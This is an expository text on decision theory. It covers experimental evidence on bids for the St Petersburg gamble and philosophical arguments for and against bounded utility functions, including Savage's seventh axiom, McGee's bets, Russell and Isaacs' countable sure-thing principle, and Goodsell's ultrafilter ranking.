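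### Bids for the St Petersburg gamble

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) let 20 students at Duke University bid real money for the gamble. The prizes were $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, so nobody could win less than $1. Each student had received $5 or $10 a week earlier, so the stake would feel like their own money. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people said what they would pay in a hypothetical version, and their median was $1.50.

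These bids are too low for a limit on utility to explain. Suppose every dollar counts equally up to some cap, as in Cramer's first reply, and dollars beyond it count for nothing. The player has a 1/2 chance of $1, a 1/4 chance of $2 and a 1/4 chance of something more. For the gamble to be worth $1.75, the cap has to be $3 (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75), so the typical bidder would have to think a million dollars is no better than $3.

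An unbounded function comes closer. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, and we ignore the money the player already has, the gamble is worth exactly $2. But hardly anyone explained their bid in terms of utility. Of 254 comments that Hayden and Platt collected, 8 mentioned the diminishing value of money, while 105 mentioned the chances of winning particular amounts.

Hayden and Platt think people bid roughly the median payout, which lies between $1 and $2. They also offered versions that stopped after a fixed number of tosses. Between three tosses and fifteen, the largest prize rises from $8 to $32,768 and the average payout from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bid was always $1.50 or $2. When they offered a series of 10, 100 or 1,000 games, people bid more per game. The median of the average payout per game also rises with the length of the series, because a longer series is more likely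 to include a big win.

Expertise makes little difference to bids. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989) found in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox* that experts and novices followed a similar shortcut. Both groups bid about as much as the game pays when the first heads comes on the second toss, because getting heads takes two tosses on average.

Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) offers a different explanation, that people treat small chances as zero. More than 230 economics students in Granada bid in auctions for games whose prizes started at €1 and went up to different maximums. The table compares their average bids with each game's average payout and its worth if utility is the logarithm of the prize.

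| Largest prize | Average payout | Average bid | Worth under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | €3.00 | €1.44 | €1.92 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €2.06 | €1.96 |
| €64 | €4.00 | €2.09 | €1.98 |
| €128 | €4.50 | €2.16 | €1.99 |
| €1,024 | €6.00 | €2.12 | €2.00 |

Bids rose when the largest prize increased from €16 to €32, but not when it increased further. In a survey of 361 people in Hannover, the median bid was likewise €2 when the largest prize was €16 and €3 for every larger prize. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore chances below 1 in 32, the threshold Nicolas Bernoulli had suggested. He rejects a limit on utility because it would make €32 as good as unlimited wealth.

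The flat part of the table could also arise without anybody ignoring small chances. Under logarithmic utility, raising the largest prize from €32 to €1,024 adds only four cents to the game's value, too little for these auctions to detect. The rise from €16 to €32 is better evidence for Neugebauer's explanation, because logarithmic utility again predicts an increase of four cents and the average bid rose by 62 cents, although different classes bid in the two auctions.

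A cut-off of 1 in 32 can't be a general attitude to risk either. The mathematician d'Alembert proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, and the historian Edward Gibbon asked whether we would feel at ease if our name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a draw to choose someone to die immediately. Neugebauer accepts that the right cut-off depends on what is at stake. People who ignore a 1 in 32 chance of winning €32 may think it isn't worth their attention, so their choice is little evidence of how they would value a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives.

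Some of the bids look like mistakes. Of the 220 people who made hypothetical bids in Hayden and Platt's study, 40 offered less than $1 for a game that always pays at least $1. In an earlier trial that Neugebauer ran with 115 first-year students, the median bid in every group was below the guaranteed minimum of €1. If these bids were the most that people would pay, no utility function that rises with money could fit them. But the bidders may have distrusted the offer, disliked gambling or hoped for a bargain. Stated prices are also a poor guide to what people will actually pay. In the Hannover survey, 99 people named a price of €5 or more, but only 19 of them bought the game when the interviewer offered it for €5.

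### Choosing a gamble and naming its price

People seem more willing to take these gambles when an experimenter sets the price. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people in Magdeburg nine coin-toss bets. The bets allowed at most one toss, two tosses, and so on up to nine. Each paid €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, €4 if it came on the second, €8 on the third, and so on, but nothing if heads never came. Each bet cost 25 cents less than its average payout, and participants used their own money. The experimenters picked one of each person's nine decisions at random and carried it out.

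Eighty per cent of participants accepted the three-toss bet at €2.75, and 53 per cent accepted the five-toss bet at €4.75. Both bets have a median payout of €2, so anyone who valued them at the median would have refused both. Acceptance fell to 17 per cent for the nine-toss bet at €8.75. Those who refused it weren't maximising their average winnings, which would have meant taking all nine bets.

The prices may have suggested to people what the bets were worth. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* describes how measurements of utility similarly differ depending on whether people choose between two options or name numbers directly. If a person would pay €4.75 for a bet when asked to accept or refuse it, but would offer only €2 when asked to name a price, we can't read her utility function from either answer alone.

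### Risk aversion and wealth

Economists often summarise a person's caution in a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is the same at every level of wealth w, her utility function is

u(w) = w^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ln w if γ = 1

No constant γ makes utility bounded both above and below. If γ is less than 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper one, as with γ = 1/2, where utility is 2√w. If γ is greater than 1, utility has an upper limit but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/w, which rises towards 0 as she gets richer but never reaches it. If γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and has neither limit.

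An upper limit on the utility of wealth can make a person refuse an even bet however much she could win. With γ = 2, for example, she would refuse any coin flip that might cost her half her wealth. Her utility from wealth W is −1/W, which is always below 0. Losing half her wealth would lower it to −2/W, so even if winning raised it to 0, the average would only equal the −1/W she already has.

Estimates of γ vary widely with the method and the kind of decision. Many fall between 1 and 3, but some are below 1 and others above 10. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, the value above which utility has an upper limit.

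Some people refused Cox and colleagues' six-toss bet, which cost €5.75 and paid €6 on average. Suppose one of them owned €20,000 in all. If the curve of her utility function explains her refusal, her γ must be at least about 120. She would then also refuse a coin flip that might cost her €120, even if she could win all the money in the world. Probably nobody who turned down the six-toss bet would refuse that coin flip. Something else must explain the refusals, such as a dislike of losing any money at all, so we can't use them to work out where anybody's utility levels off.

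Larger gambles avoid this problem, but estimates from them still have to be extrapolated. An estimate from people's investments or insurance describes how they value wealth within the range they might actually have. The assumption that γ stays the same beyond that range serves to keep the formula simple. Someone's γ could be 2 up to a billion euros and 1/2 above that. Her utility would then have no upper limit, even though every estimate from her actual choices would suggest one.

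### Choices about years of life

Choices about survival are closer to the bet on a life. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery may give a patient a better chance of surviving five years than radiotherapy, but the operation itself can kill. The patients were very reluctant to risk immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival figures, they found that radiotherapy was the better treatment for several of them.

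Doctor et al. (2004) list this among the results that count against quality-adjusted life years, a measure used in health economics. In its simplest form, the measure values a healthy life in proportion to its length. A patient who would accept a shorter life on average to avoid an immediate risk doesn't value life that way. But this is evidence only against a linear utility function. Square-root and logarithmic functions also favour the safer treatment, and neither has an upper limit.

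A patient could also refuse surgery for a reason unconnected with the value of later years, because she gives the chance of dying more weight than its probability. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), devised a way to tell these reasons apart. Suppose a coin flip decides how long a woman will live, and she is indifferent between the two gambles in each of these pairs:

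- 20 years on heads and 5 on tails, or 12 years on heads and 8 on tails
- 31 years on heads and 5 on tails, or 20 years on heads and 8 on tails

In the first pair, going from 12 to 20 years on heads exactly makes up for going from 8 to 5 on tails. In the second, going from 20 to 31 years makes up for the same loss. The two gains therefore have equal utility, even if she doesn't treat heads and tails as equally likely, as long as she gives them the same weights in both pairs.

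Wakker and Deneffe put questions of this kind to 54 people, most of them medical residents or students, who imagined choosing between two operations. They also measured utility with the usual comparisons between gambles and sure outcomes, and repeated the experiment with money. People were more averse to risk with years of life than with money. But the new method gave utility functions that curved about equally for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution to departures from expected utility.

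If the same is true when people refuse to bet their lives at very long odds, part of the refusal comes from how they treat the risk of death rather than from a limit on how good a life could be. But the participants weren't facing real operations, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do at odds of one in a billion.

The method also suggests a way to test for an upper limit on utility without using tiny chances. We can continue the woman's series by asking how many years on heads, instead of 31, would make up for dropping from eight years to five on tails, then repeating the question with her answer in place of 31. Each step adds the same amount of utility, so her utility has no upper limit if she can always name a long enough life. If she reaches a point where no length of life would make up for the loss, her utility has a limit. Nobody can continue the test forever, and after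 a few steps the lives would be longer than any human has lived. But a person might find these coin flips easier to judge than a one-in-a-billion chance.

Many medical studies can't test whether a person's utility is unbounded, because they use a short list of health states, and utility on a finite list is always bounded. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, for example, assigns a utility of 0 to death and 1 to the highest level of satisfaction.

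Different methods of measuring utility can give different answers. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues asked 30 men who were free of disease after testicular cancer to value several states of health. One method used the risk of death a man would accept to avoid a state, and the other used the years of life he would give up to avoid it. The first method gave significantly higher utilities until the researchers adjusted for how the men valued extra years of life.

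### Paying to save more birds

Surveys about helping others sometimes seem to show that utility has a very low limit. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They asked separate groups about 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these amounts measured utility, it would already be close to its limit at 2,000 birds.

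But each person saw only one of the numbers and may not have known whether it was large for a bird population. Someone who pictured a single bird covered in oil and offered what seemed a decent sum for a good cause would have given much the same answer in any group. If she would pay more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000 after seeing both figures, the flat averages reflect a difficulty with large numbers rather than her values. If she would still offer the same amount, the averages are better evidence of what she cares about.

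We still couldn't work out her utility function from her answer. She can't pay more than she has, and she may want to keep money for other causes. The survey also included no gambles over different numbers of birds. She might offer $80 in every case and yet prefer a 1/50 chance of saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000 for certain. If saving none has a utility of zero, saving 200,000 would then have more than 50 times the utility of saving 2,000.

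### Prospect theory and infinite value

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices without assuming expected utility. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also overweight small probabilities, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. The original theory has an editing stage, in which people discard extremely unlikely outcomes before comparing gambles.

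The cumulative version of 1992 has no such stage. It weights outcomes by rank, much as Buchak's theory does. With Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates for gains, a prize of x has a value of x^0.88, and a chance p of getting at least a given prize has the weight

w(p) = p^0.61/[p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

A 1 per cent chance then gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent, and a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight more than 200 times its probability.

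These weights give the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value. Each extra toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. The toss also halves the chance of winning, but when that chance is very small, its weight falls only by a factor of 2^0.61, or about 1.53. Each further prize therefore adds about 20 per cent more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

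Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, found that the theory can give a gamble infinite value even when its average payout is finite. Suppose the prizes start at $1.80 and grow by 80 per cent with each toss instead of doubling. The average payout is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or $9. Under the same formula, each prize eventually contributes about 10 per cent more than the one before, so the gamble has infinite value. Expected utility with a concave function, one with diminishing returns, never gives infinite value to a gamble with a finite average payout.

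Tversky and Kahneman estimated their formula from choices over modest prizes, and it fails when we extend it to enormous ones, so nobody concludes that people value a $9 gamble infinitely. We could repair the formula by limiting the value of prizes or by restoring the rule that people discard very unlikely outcomes. Both repairs fit the original choices equally well, but only limiting the value of prizes makes value bounded.

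Probability weighting also fits the auction results poorly. If people exaggerate small chances, they should pay noticeably more when the largest prize rises from €32 to €1,024, and they don't. Yet people who buy lottery tickets do seem to give a tiny chance too much weight. Lottery sellers advertise the jackpot, while the largest prize in a St Petersburg gamble is one line in a long list, so people may consider a small chance only when something draws their attention to it. If so, no fixed rule for weighting probabilities would describe their choices.

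### Whether any utility function fits

Some critics conclude that people don't have utility functions at all, bounded or unbounded. The best-known evidence comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, a person first chooses between these two options:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

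She then chooses between two others:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility v. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be more than 1.1. No value of v satisfies both conditions. Together, the two preferences violate the independence axiom, because each pair offers an 11 per cent chance of the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. The pairs differ only in the other 89 per cent of cases, when A and B both pay $1 million and C and D both pay nothing.

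This derivation doesn't depend on how high utility can go, so replacing an unbounded function with a bounded one or changing the curve doesn't help.

Framing effects, like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease study, are a deeper problem, because no function of outcomes can explain a preference that changes with the wording. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) gave 238 patients and two other groups figures for lung cancer treatments. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive relative to radiotherapy when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying.

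A defender of utility functions can answer that a rough fit is good enough, since expected utility may predict most of a person's purchases and medical decisions even if it fails for a few carefully designed pairs of choices. That is a fair reply for an economist forecasting demand for insurance. It is less useful for settling whether utility is bounded, because that dispute concerns extreme decisions, where we have no reason to expect a rough fit to hold.

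The defender can also treat some violations as errors. This is convincing for framing, since few patients would still choose surgery under one description and radiotherapy under the other once they saw that the figures were the same. Allais's choices are harder to dismiss because some people keep them after hearing the argument, although Savage changed his own. A person might say that getting nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, getting nothing in B is worse than getting nothing in D, and a utility function can fit both choices.

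Wakker and Deneffe designed their method for advisers who want a client to resolve her inconsistencies. Someone who made Allais's choices and decided they were a mistake would have to give up one of them. Suppose getting nothing is worth zero to her. If she keeps A over B, $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million. If she keeps D over C, it is worth more than 1.1 times as much. Her original choices don't show which one she should keep, and neither correction determines whether her utility for larger amounts has a limit.

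## Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

A person can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and have an unbounded utility function as long as each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes. If she must also rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg gamble, she can't always do so by comparing expected utilities. Adding one unit of utility to every prize in that gamble clearly makes it better, but its expected utility is infinite either way.

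A further rule might fill that gap. The more serious problem is that, once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, unbounded utility contradicts several principles that seem as reasonable as the axioms. To keep the function, she must give up one of those principles or refuse to rank some gambles.

### Savage's seventh axiom

A person who satisfies Savage's first six axioms, P1 to P6, ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Savage added a seventh, P7, to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. In the version in Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, P7 requires that if one gamble is at least as good as every outcome a second gamble might produce, then the first is at least as good as the second. For example, someone who would rather go to Cardiff than win any of the prizes in a raffle should prefer going to Cardiff to having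 a raffle ticket.

The St Petersburg gamble, with prizes in units of utility, shows why P7 requires utility to be bounded. If we raise the prize for heads on the first toss from 2 units to 3, the improved gamble is better than the original, because it gives a larger prize with probability 1/2 and the same prize otherwise. But the original is better than any single outcome, because for every n it is better than a version that stops after n tosses, which is worth n units. It is therefore better than each of the improved gamble's prizes of 3, 4, 8, 16 and so on. P7 then implies that the original is at least as good as the improved gamble, which contradicts the improved gamble being better.

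A person with an unbounded utility function has to reject P7 and accept that a gamble can be better than every prize it offers. This can't happen with a bounded function, because a gamble's expected utility is then never higher than the utilities of all its prizes. Goodsell points out that anyone who plays a gamble that is better than all its prizes is certain to be disappointed. A player who learned that she had won a million units would gladly swap them for a new ticket. This is odd but not contradictory, because before the tosses she has some chance of every larger prize, and afterwards she has only the prize she won.

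### McGee's bets

McGee argues that a bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by offering an infinite sequence of bets, each of which she wants to accept. We can base such a sequence on a coin tossed until it lands heads. The table shows the utility she gains or loses from each of the first three bets, and the total from the whole sequence.

| First heads on toss | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | All bets |
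|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | +3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −1 |

Bet 1 has an expected utility of −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, so she accepts it. Bet 2 has an expected utility of −4/4 + 9/8 = 1/8, and bet 3 has 1/16. In general, she loses 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 units on bet n if heads comes on toss n and wins 3 × 2ⁿ − 3 if it comes on the next toss, so the bet's expected utility is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Every bet is favourable, but if she accepts them all, she is certain to lose. If heads comes on the first toss, she loses one unit on bet 1. If it comes later, she wins one bet but loses one unit more than that on the next. (In the bottom row, where bet 3 wins 21, bet 4 loses 22.)

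The wins have to roughly double from one bet to the next, so a person whose utility has an upper limit would eventually turn a bet down.

However, someone who accepts only finitely many of these bets doesn't face a certain loss. If she takes the first ten, she has a one in 2,048 chance of winning 3,069 units and will almost certainly lose one. Anyone with an unbounded utility function accepts long shots of this kind. But she would always rather accept one more bet, so there is no best place to stop.

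People with bounded utility functions can have the same difficulty. In a 2004 example by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many slices. Each slice is worth eating, but she will lose paradise if she eats infinitely many. If Eve judges each slice separately, she will eat them all and lose paradise, even if her utility function is bounded. McGee's bets may therefore show only that we shouldn't make infinitely many decisions one at a time.

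### Improving every part of a gamble

A proof from an online discussion reaches a contradiction with a single gamble and no bookmaker. Let X₀ be some outcome and X₁ a better one. If a person's utility has no upper limit, we can find an outcome X₂ so good that she prefers a coin flip between X₂ and X₀ to getting X₁ for certain. We can then find X₄ such that she prefers a coin flip between X₄ and X₀ to X₂, and continue in the same way for X₈, X₁₆ and so on. If her utility is linear in the number of happy lives, the first five outcomes could be 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 happy lives.

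Now mix all these outcomes into one gamble, writing 1/4 X₁ for a 1/4 chance of X₁:

1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

We replace each part with something she likes better. X₁ is better than X₀, so a coin flip between the two is better than X₀ for certain, and we put that in place of X₀. In place of X₁ we put the coin flip between X₂ and X₀, in place of X₂ the coin flip between X₄ and X₀, and so on. This gives

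1/2 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁) + 1/4 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂) + 1/8 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄) + …

We find the chances in the new gamble by collecting the terms. X₀ appears in every bracket, so its chance is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The chance of X₁ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of X₂ is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the chance of X₄ is 1/16. These are the chances we began with, so we have improved every part of the gamble and ended up with the same gamble. If improving every part improves the whole, the gamble is better than itself.

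The proof doesn't use utilities or averages. It doesn't assume that the person can compare every pair of gambles or that her preferences are transitive. Assigning the gamble an infinite value, or a more exotic kind of number, therefore doesn't help. She instead has to deny that improving every one of infinitely many parts must improve the whole.

A second proof lets her keep less. It applies to anyone who thinks that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, as most people who accept unbounded utility probably do. Suppose a gamble pays +1 unit with chance 1/2, −3 with chance 1/4, +7 with chance 1/8, −15 with chance 1/16, +31 with chance 1/32 and so on. We can divide it into parts in two ways:

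- If we pair +1 with −3, +7 with −15 and so on, the first outcome in each pair is twice as likely as the second. The first pair averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, and so does every other pair.
- If we leave +1 on its own and pair −3 with +7, −15 with +31 and so on, every pair averages +1/3.

Every part is worse than 0 in the first division and better than 0 in the second, so the gamble should be both worse and better than 0. This proof assumes only that a gamble is better than a fixed outcome if all its parts are, which is harder to reject than the principle about improving every part. The first proof still applies to someone whose utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, but the second doesn't.

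Both proofs are compatible with someone having unbounded preferences. A person can prefer long shots, however small the chance of winning, and break these principles whenever she considers gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

### Lin's ticket

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that violating the countable sure-thing principle has practical disadvantages. The principle applies when we divide the possibilities into infinitely many exclusive cases, each with some chance of occurring. If one gamble is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some case, it must be better overall. With finitely many cases, this is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

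Their character Lin values every dollar equally, without limit, and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical gamble and to add $100. The taxi costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the stranger's gamble first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

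The same thing would have happened whatever the other ticket had won. Lin was certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home, although she preferred the better option at every step. Unlike McGee's argument, this one needs only two decisions.

If Lin foresees her change of mind, she may pay to avoid learning what her ticket has won. Suppose the stranger will come to her house unless she pays him $50. He will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to swap his ticket, whose result is still unknown, for hers plus $100. Lin knows she will accept no matter what her ticket has won. She now considers that a bad trade, so she pays the $50. She would have done better to let him in and keep her ticket.

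For similar reasons, Lin would reject advice from a friend who shares her values and knows more than she does. If the friend knows the result of one ticket, they will always recommend the other.

Russell and Isaacs argue that we usually defend the ordinary sure-thing principle by pointing to these same faults in people who violate it. The defence doesn't depend on how many cases there are, since a question can have infinitely many possible answers. Some philosophers reply that a person's decisions at different times needn't be consistent with each other, any more than two people's decisions must be. But the same reply would excuse people who violate the ordinary principle, and they would then have no reason to rank even finite gambles by expected utility.

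The countable principle doesn't quite require a bounded function. It rules out any endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, but it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever gamble gives her a higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function fits her preferences, but she satisfies the principle. A person could likewise value eternal life infinitely more than any finite life, though the value of ever longer finite lives would still have to level off.

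Russell and Isaacs admit that they aren't sure what to think. They consider a man who would give up a dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable to them, but anyone who shares his preferences can end up in Lin's position.

### Dropping the countable principle

Goodsell prefers to keep unbounded utility and drop the countable principle. He illustrates the choice with two St Petersburg gambles on the same series of coin tosses. One counts from the first toss, and the other counts from the second. They offer the same prizes with the same chances, so they seem equally good.

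Suppose we learn that, after the first toss, the coin took n more tosses to land heads. The gamble that ignores the first toss then pays 2ⁿ. The other pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was tails, an average of 2ⁿ + 1. This second gamble is better by one unit for every n, so by the countable principle it is better overall, although the two gambles seemed equally good.

Some decision theorists reject the argument's other premise, that gambles with the same prizes and chances must be equally good. Goodsell shows that this isn't enough, because we can still derive a contradiction from the countable principle if we keep that premise only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The derivation compares both gambles with a third, which depends on a separate coin. He concludes that anyone with unbounded utility should reject the countable principle.

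He then proves that the principles he keeps are consistent. They include completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance and Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle. The theory also lets us attach any outcomes to any results of the coin tosses, so it has to rank the St Petersburg gamble and every variant of it.

The proof works by capping the prizes. For any number t, we treat every outcome above t as worth t and every outcome below −t as worth −t, which gives each gamble a finite average. We rank one gamble at least as high as another if its capped average is at least as high for every large enough t. With a cap of 1,024, for example, the St Petersburg gamble averages 11 units, and the version with an extra unit on every prize averages about 11.998. As the cap rises, the gap approaches one unit, so this method correctly ranks the second version higher.

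For some pairs of gambles, which one ranks higher keeps changing as the cap rises. Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a standard mathematical tool, to settle all these cases at once without violating the other principles. The resulting ranking is complete and agrees with expected utility for all finite gambles, so a person can have an unbounded utility function and consistent preferences over all gambles.

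But the utility function no longer determines a person's preferences among these gambles. Suppose a gamble has a 1/4 chance each of utility +2 and −2, a 1/8 chance each of +4 and −4, and so on, with the utilities doubling as the probabilities halve. Goodsell shows that his principles allow a person to rank this gamble above every outcome, below every outcome, or equal to any outcome she chooses. Two people could therefore agree on every utility and probability, satisfy all his principles, and still disagree about whether to take the gamble.

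Goodsell's principles don't even guarantee that a person follows expected utility when it is finite. A gamble that pays n units with chance 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2. Its capped average is always below 2, so one ranking that satisfies the principles places it below a guaranteed 2 units. Another such ranking, which disregards differences that shrink to nothing as the cap rises, ranks them equally. He thinks we should be suspicious of expected utility in such cases, because the natural argument for it requires adding up infinitely many contributions at once and so relies on something like the countable principle.

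In a chapter called "Symmetries of Value", Goodsell considers rules that would settle more cases. If one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when we add the same amount to every outcome in both, or multiply every outcome by the same positive number. Wilkinson used a similar rule about multiplication to defend recklessness. A third rule is that swapping every gain for an equal loss, and vice versa, should reverse the ranking. Goodsell proves that these rules are consistent with his other principles, though none of them follows from those principles.

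The third rule implies that the gamble with equal gains and losses is worth exactly 0. Reversing its signs leaves it unchanged, so if it were better than 0, it would also have to be worse than 0. Goodsell reports that the rules also give some other gambles exact values that he finds shocking.

A stronger rule about scale would contradict his theory. By definition, a 1/2 chance of utility 2, with 0 otherwise, is as good as utility 1 for certain. We might expect the same to hold for gambles, so that a 1/2 chance of playing for double prizes would be as good as playing for the ordinary ones. For the St Petersburg gamble, a 1/2 chance of playing for double prizes means a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, with a 1/2 chance of nothing. The ordinary gamble has the same chances of 4, 8 and all the larger prizes, but pays 2 where the other pays nothing, so it is better. So we can't treat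 the gamble as if it were just an outcome with a very high utility.

This problem also affects the argument for unbounded utility that compared a lottery among a thousand strangers with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them all. Goodsell proves that if infinitely many people could exist, the general principle that only each person's own chances matter conflicts with very modest principles of decision theory, so he avoids relying on it. The principle could be restricted to a fixed, finite group, but it would then be a less obvious starting point for an argument about unlimited numbers.

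In Goodsell's theory, an unbounded utility function accurately summarizes a person's preferences among finite gambles. The function doesn't determine her other preferences, so to describe them we have to add more rules or list them individually.

### Whether anyone could offer the gamble

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a shorter reply in 1965. He wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, because he is pretending to have "an indefinitely large bank". Jeffrey knew that the prizes might be years of happy life instead of money, but nobody can guarantee those as the result of a coin toss either.

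Goodsell answers that the gamble doesn't need a guarantee. The person only has to give some chance to the claim that each prize will arrive, and those chances can shrink towards zero as long as they don't shrink too fast. For example, suppose she thinks that a prize of 2ᵏ units has a 1/k chance of being real, so that she gives a prize of 2¹⁰⁰ units only a one per cent chance. The kth toss then adds

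1/2ᵏ × 1/k × 2ᵏ = 1/k

to her expected utility, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the chance is 1/k² instead, the total is only about 1.64. Jeffrey's reply works if her trust falls as fast as in the second case, but he gives no reason to think that it must.

The problem can also arise without a casino gamble. If utility rises with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's theory requires the expected number of lives in the universe to be finite. Goodsell compares this with the amount of gold or the number of stars in the universe, and doubts that decision theory can show that any of these has a finite expected value.

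The philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong try to exclude the gamble by linking probability to knowledge. They hold that everything a person knows has probability 1, and that she always knows some limit on how good or bad the outcomes of her options could be. For instance, she might know that a coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row, in which case the prizes that depend on such a run have probability zero.

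Goodsell objects that she would still become more certain of this on seeing heads on the third toss, which makes little sense if she was already as certain as possible. He also imagines a dart that lands at random on a board. We can divide the board into infinitely many regions and offer a prize for each, with a utility inversely proportional to the chance of hitting that region, so that every region adds one unit to the expected utility. To keep the total from being infinite, Smith and Hong would have to say that the dart is certain to land on one of finitely many points, or explain why nobody could attach those prizes to the regions. But if the dart were certain to hit one of those points, the person ought to stake everything she has on its doing so in return for a chocolate bar.

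### Finite lists of outcomes

We could instead require every gamble to have finitely many possible outcomes. Savage considered this, and noted that a human life could have only finitely many lengths if we round to the nearest microsecond and assume that nobody will live beyond a thousand years. But he thought that the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics, where they often simplify problems.

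Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage wanted his system to explain what a person's probabilities and utilities are, which is a philosophical aim. For that purpose, they think a theory needs to cover only choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes in total. The first six axioms then suffice without P7, so utility need not be bounded.

They have another reason to distrust the larger system. Savage assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens. If one outcome of a trip is arriving by plane at a certain time, a traveller would have to evaluate an act that gets her there by plane even if the airline cancels the flight. Gaifman and Liu show that if we keep to finite gambles, we need only two acts of this kind, one better than the other. The St Petersburg gamble depends on a similar freedom to attach any outcome to any event, so someone who finds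 that freedom unrealistic has a principled reason to leave the gamble out.

On this view, an unbounded function summarises a person's preferences just as well as a bounded one could. It fits her choices from every finite list of outcomes. No single bounded function fits them all, because the lists include better and better outcomes, but for any one list, some bounded function fits her choices equally well.

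It is harder to believe that people's uncertainty takes this form. If the coordinator asked how many people might ever live, she would have to give some number a small chance and every larger number no chance at all, however much evidence for a larger number she might later receive. Parents have a similar problem when they decide how to raise a child. Each choice the child will face may have finitely many outcomes, but if there is no limit to how many choices the child might face, there is no limit to how many outcomes the parents' decision could have.

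### Beliefs that keep the average finite

A gamble can have infinitely many outcomes without causing any trouble if the chances shrink fast enough. Suppose that, for each k from 1 upwards, a person thinks there is a 3/4ᵏ chance that exactly 2ᵏ happy people will exist. The chances are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, which add up to 1. With the linear function, her expected utility is

3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + … = 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3

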